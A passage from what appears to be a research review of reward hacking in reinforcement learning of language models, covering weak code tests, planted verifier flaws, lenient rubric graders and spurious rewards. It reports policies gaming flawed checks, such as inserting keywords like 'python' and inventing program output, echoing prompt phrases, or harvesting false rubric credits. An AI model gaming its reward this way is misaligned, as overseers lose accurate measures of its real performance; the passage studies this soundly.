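If the policies had learned to exploit the weak tests, false positives should have become a larger share of the rewarded programs. They made up 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so there was no detectable growth. A preregistered follow-up trained the other two models for 800 steps, with three runs per arm, and again found no growth. The evidence is strong for the DeepSeek model but weaker for the Llama model, where the follow-up had roughly a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

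The other main evidence is exploratory and comes from the untrained models. The experimenter chose 11 tasks that kept producing false positives, sampled new programs from the untrained models, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, these programs gave the task's characteristic wrong output at least as often as the false positives from trained policies did. Other ways of combining the three models give 7 or 10 tasks. Without this control, an experimenter who saw the same wrong output in run after run might easily have concluded that the policies learned it in training.

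The base-model control shows which errors the models made before training, but not how many. The growth test measures the share of passing programs that are false positives, so it can miss a rise in their number. Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs pass the weak tests early in training, including 75 false positives, and 600 pass later, including 90. The share is 15% both times, but the policy now writes 20% more wrong programs that earn reward. In the longer Llama runs, one of two estimates found a small rise of this kind. The evidence is therefore good that training didn't favour false positives over correct programs, but weaker that it left the number of false positives unchanged.

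### Why equal rewards don't separate right from wrong

The lack of growth partly follows from how GRPO works. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a task. Three are correct, one is a false positive, and four fail the weak tests. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each of the four passing programs gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. The reward therefore doesn't favor the false positive over the correct programs, or the reverse.

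Equal advantages don't guarantee that correct and wrong programs become more common at the same rate, though. Take a very simple policy that has a separate score for every possible program $y$ and writes $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, using the same exponential formula as the earlier toy model. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big),$$

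where $r(y)$ is the program's reward and $\bar{r}$ the average reward. If the policy writes a correct program 30% of the time, a false positive 10% of the time and otherwise fails, then $\bar{r} = 0.4$. The gradient is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the correct program and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the false positive. The correct program gains more, but only because it was already more common. If the probabilities were the other way round, training would favour the wrong program.

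Weak tests could therefore entrench an error on the tasks where it already dominates. In an exploratory check, the pattern of false positives across tasks hardly changed between early and late training, so this didn't happen to any noticeable degree.

The pressure towards wrong programs is strongest when they are the only ones in the group that pass. If two of eight programs are false positives and the other six fail, the false positives get +1.73 each and the rest get −0.58. Among groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive in 11.9% of groups for the Qwen model and nearly 14% for the other two models. These counts are also exploratory, but they show that the reward gave the policies a signal from which they could learn to exploit the flaw.

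The policies may have had too little practice to learn to exploit the flaw. The published counts imply 16 programs per step, eight for each of two tasks, so each of the 250 tasks came up about three times in a run. The 800-step runs doubled that, but only to about six. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is also usually no help with another, whereas the shortcut that Helff and colleagues found, listing cases, worked on every puzzle.

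All three models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote only short programs. There is weak evidence of damage. On the 47 unseen MBPP tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, the hardened Qwen arm finished 1.60 points ahead of the unhardened one, with practically no difference on the 81 clean tasks. But this result is exploratory, five tasks account for 60% of it, and the DeepSeek model showed the reverse.

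### Planted flaws that policies learned to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws that could be exploited on every problem. They used DAPO, a GRPO variant, to train two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with verifiers that also accepted certain wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved, as judged by a sound verifier.

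| What the training verifier accepted besides correct answers | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half of the wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did little harm, because nothing the policy does can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. The systematic errors did much more harm. With the 10% tolerance, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50, while no such growth appeared on MBPP. From then on, nearly every answer to a problem earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled.

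The two keywords had different effects because the policies worked them into their responses differently. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program and then made up the program's output.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a phrase: the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a sound verifier. A positive value means that the phrase tends to accompany correct answers. They then trained a separate copy of OLMo3-7B for each of several dozen three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

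| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but appeared less often. The policy stopped using that phrase and learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a sound verifier.

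Even a flaw that works on every problem can go unexploited. A Qwen model with prior instruction training never wrote "python", so a verifier flaw that accepted answers containing that word had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted such answers only half the time, the other models stopped exploiting the flaw and training was close to normal. Flaws that depended on an answer's exact length were also hard to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, likewise concludes that a policy too weak to trigger an error can't exploit it.

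Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with the MBPP results. First, a keyword that works on one sum works on all of them, so every update reinforces the same behavior, whereas most gaps in the MBPP tests are specific to one task. Second, Egashira and colleagues sampled 128,000 answers (256 per step for 500 steps), compared with about 6,400 in each 400-step MBPP run. Their main results held across three seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model, though always on the same kind of arithmetic.

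A stylistic cue in GooseReason-0.7M would be like the keyword in that the same habit would earn reward on many items. The lack of growth on MBPP therefore gives little reassurance that a policy would not learn to use such a cue. However, the keyword guaranteed the reward, while an option's style barely predicts it.

### Growing exploitation of a lenient grader

Some tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. They used a panel of three more capable models as a reference, but not in training.

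Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A rise in the share of new credits that are false doesn't by itself show that the policy was learning to exploit the grader. Suppose the policy gains 100 new credits early on, of which 39 are false, and 40 later, of which 26 are false. The false share rises from 39% to 65%, while the number of new false credits falls from 39 to 26. This could happen just because the policy is running out of criteria it can actually satisfy.

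The total scores are better evidence. The weak grader's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving. A grader that was equally lenient throughout would have scored the policy too high by the same amount at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore measures reward hacking by the divergence between two graders' scores during training, which a fixed bias in either grader can't produce. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a grader to observe when the divergence begins.

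Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the false credits by type, such as credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion. The mix of types hardly changed during training. As on MBPP, training did not produce new kinds of error, but here the policy collected increasing reward from the existing ones. An experimenter who checked only whether the errors were familiar would have mistaken this for selection. Each combination of subject and grader had only one main training run, but larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions.

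### Scores that rise under random rewards

Growth during training can also mislead, because a behaviour can become more common without the reward favouring it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards. They report that its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for incorrect answers, and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

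The policy can't have learned mathematics from random rewards, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to the model's tendency to reason in Python-style code without running it. The share of answers that used this style rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and this model's answers are more often correct when they use it.

Their explanation involves GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can increase. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards push token probabilities up and down equally often on average, but the limit gives tokens that are already likely more room to rise.

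Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't improve its accuracy. The rival explanation is contamination, mentioned earlier with Xin's missing baseline. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer competition. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, weakening a part of the network that seems to retrieve memorized answers reduced the gains on familiar problems and left performance on new ones mostly unchanged. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that random rewards can also help without contamination, so the cause is still unsettled. Either way, a higher score doesn't prove that the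 policy learned from the reward. Random rewards also often didn't help Llama and OLMo models.

*Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with such rewards as a diagnostic control, like the random-reward arm suggested earlier for Xin's experiment. Shao and colleagues' policy increased its use of code-style reasoning by at least 25 points, although no reward favoured it. So if a policy trained with a flawed verifier increased its use of a shortcut by the same amount, that would not by itself show that the flaw caused the increase.
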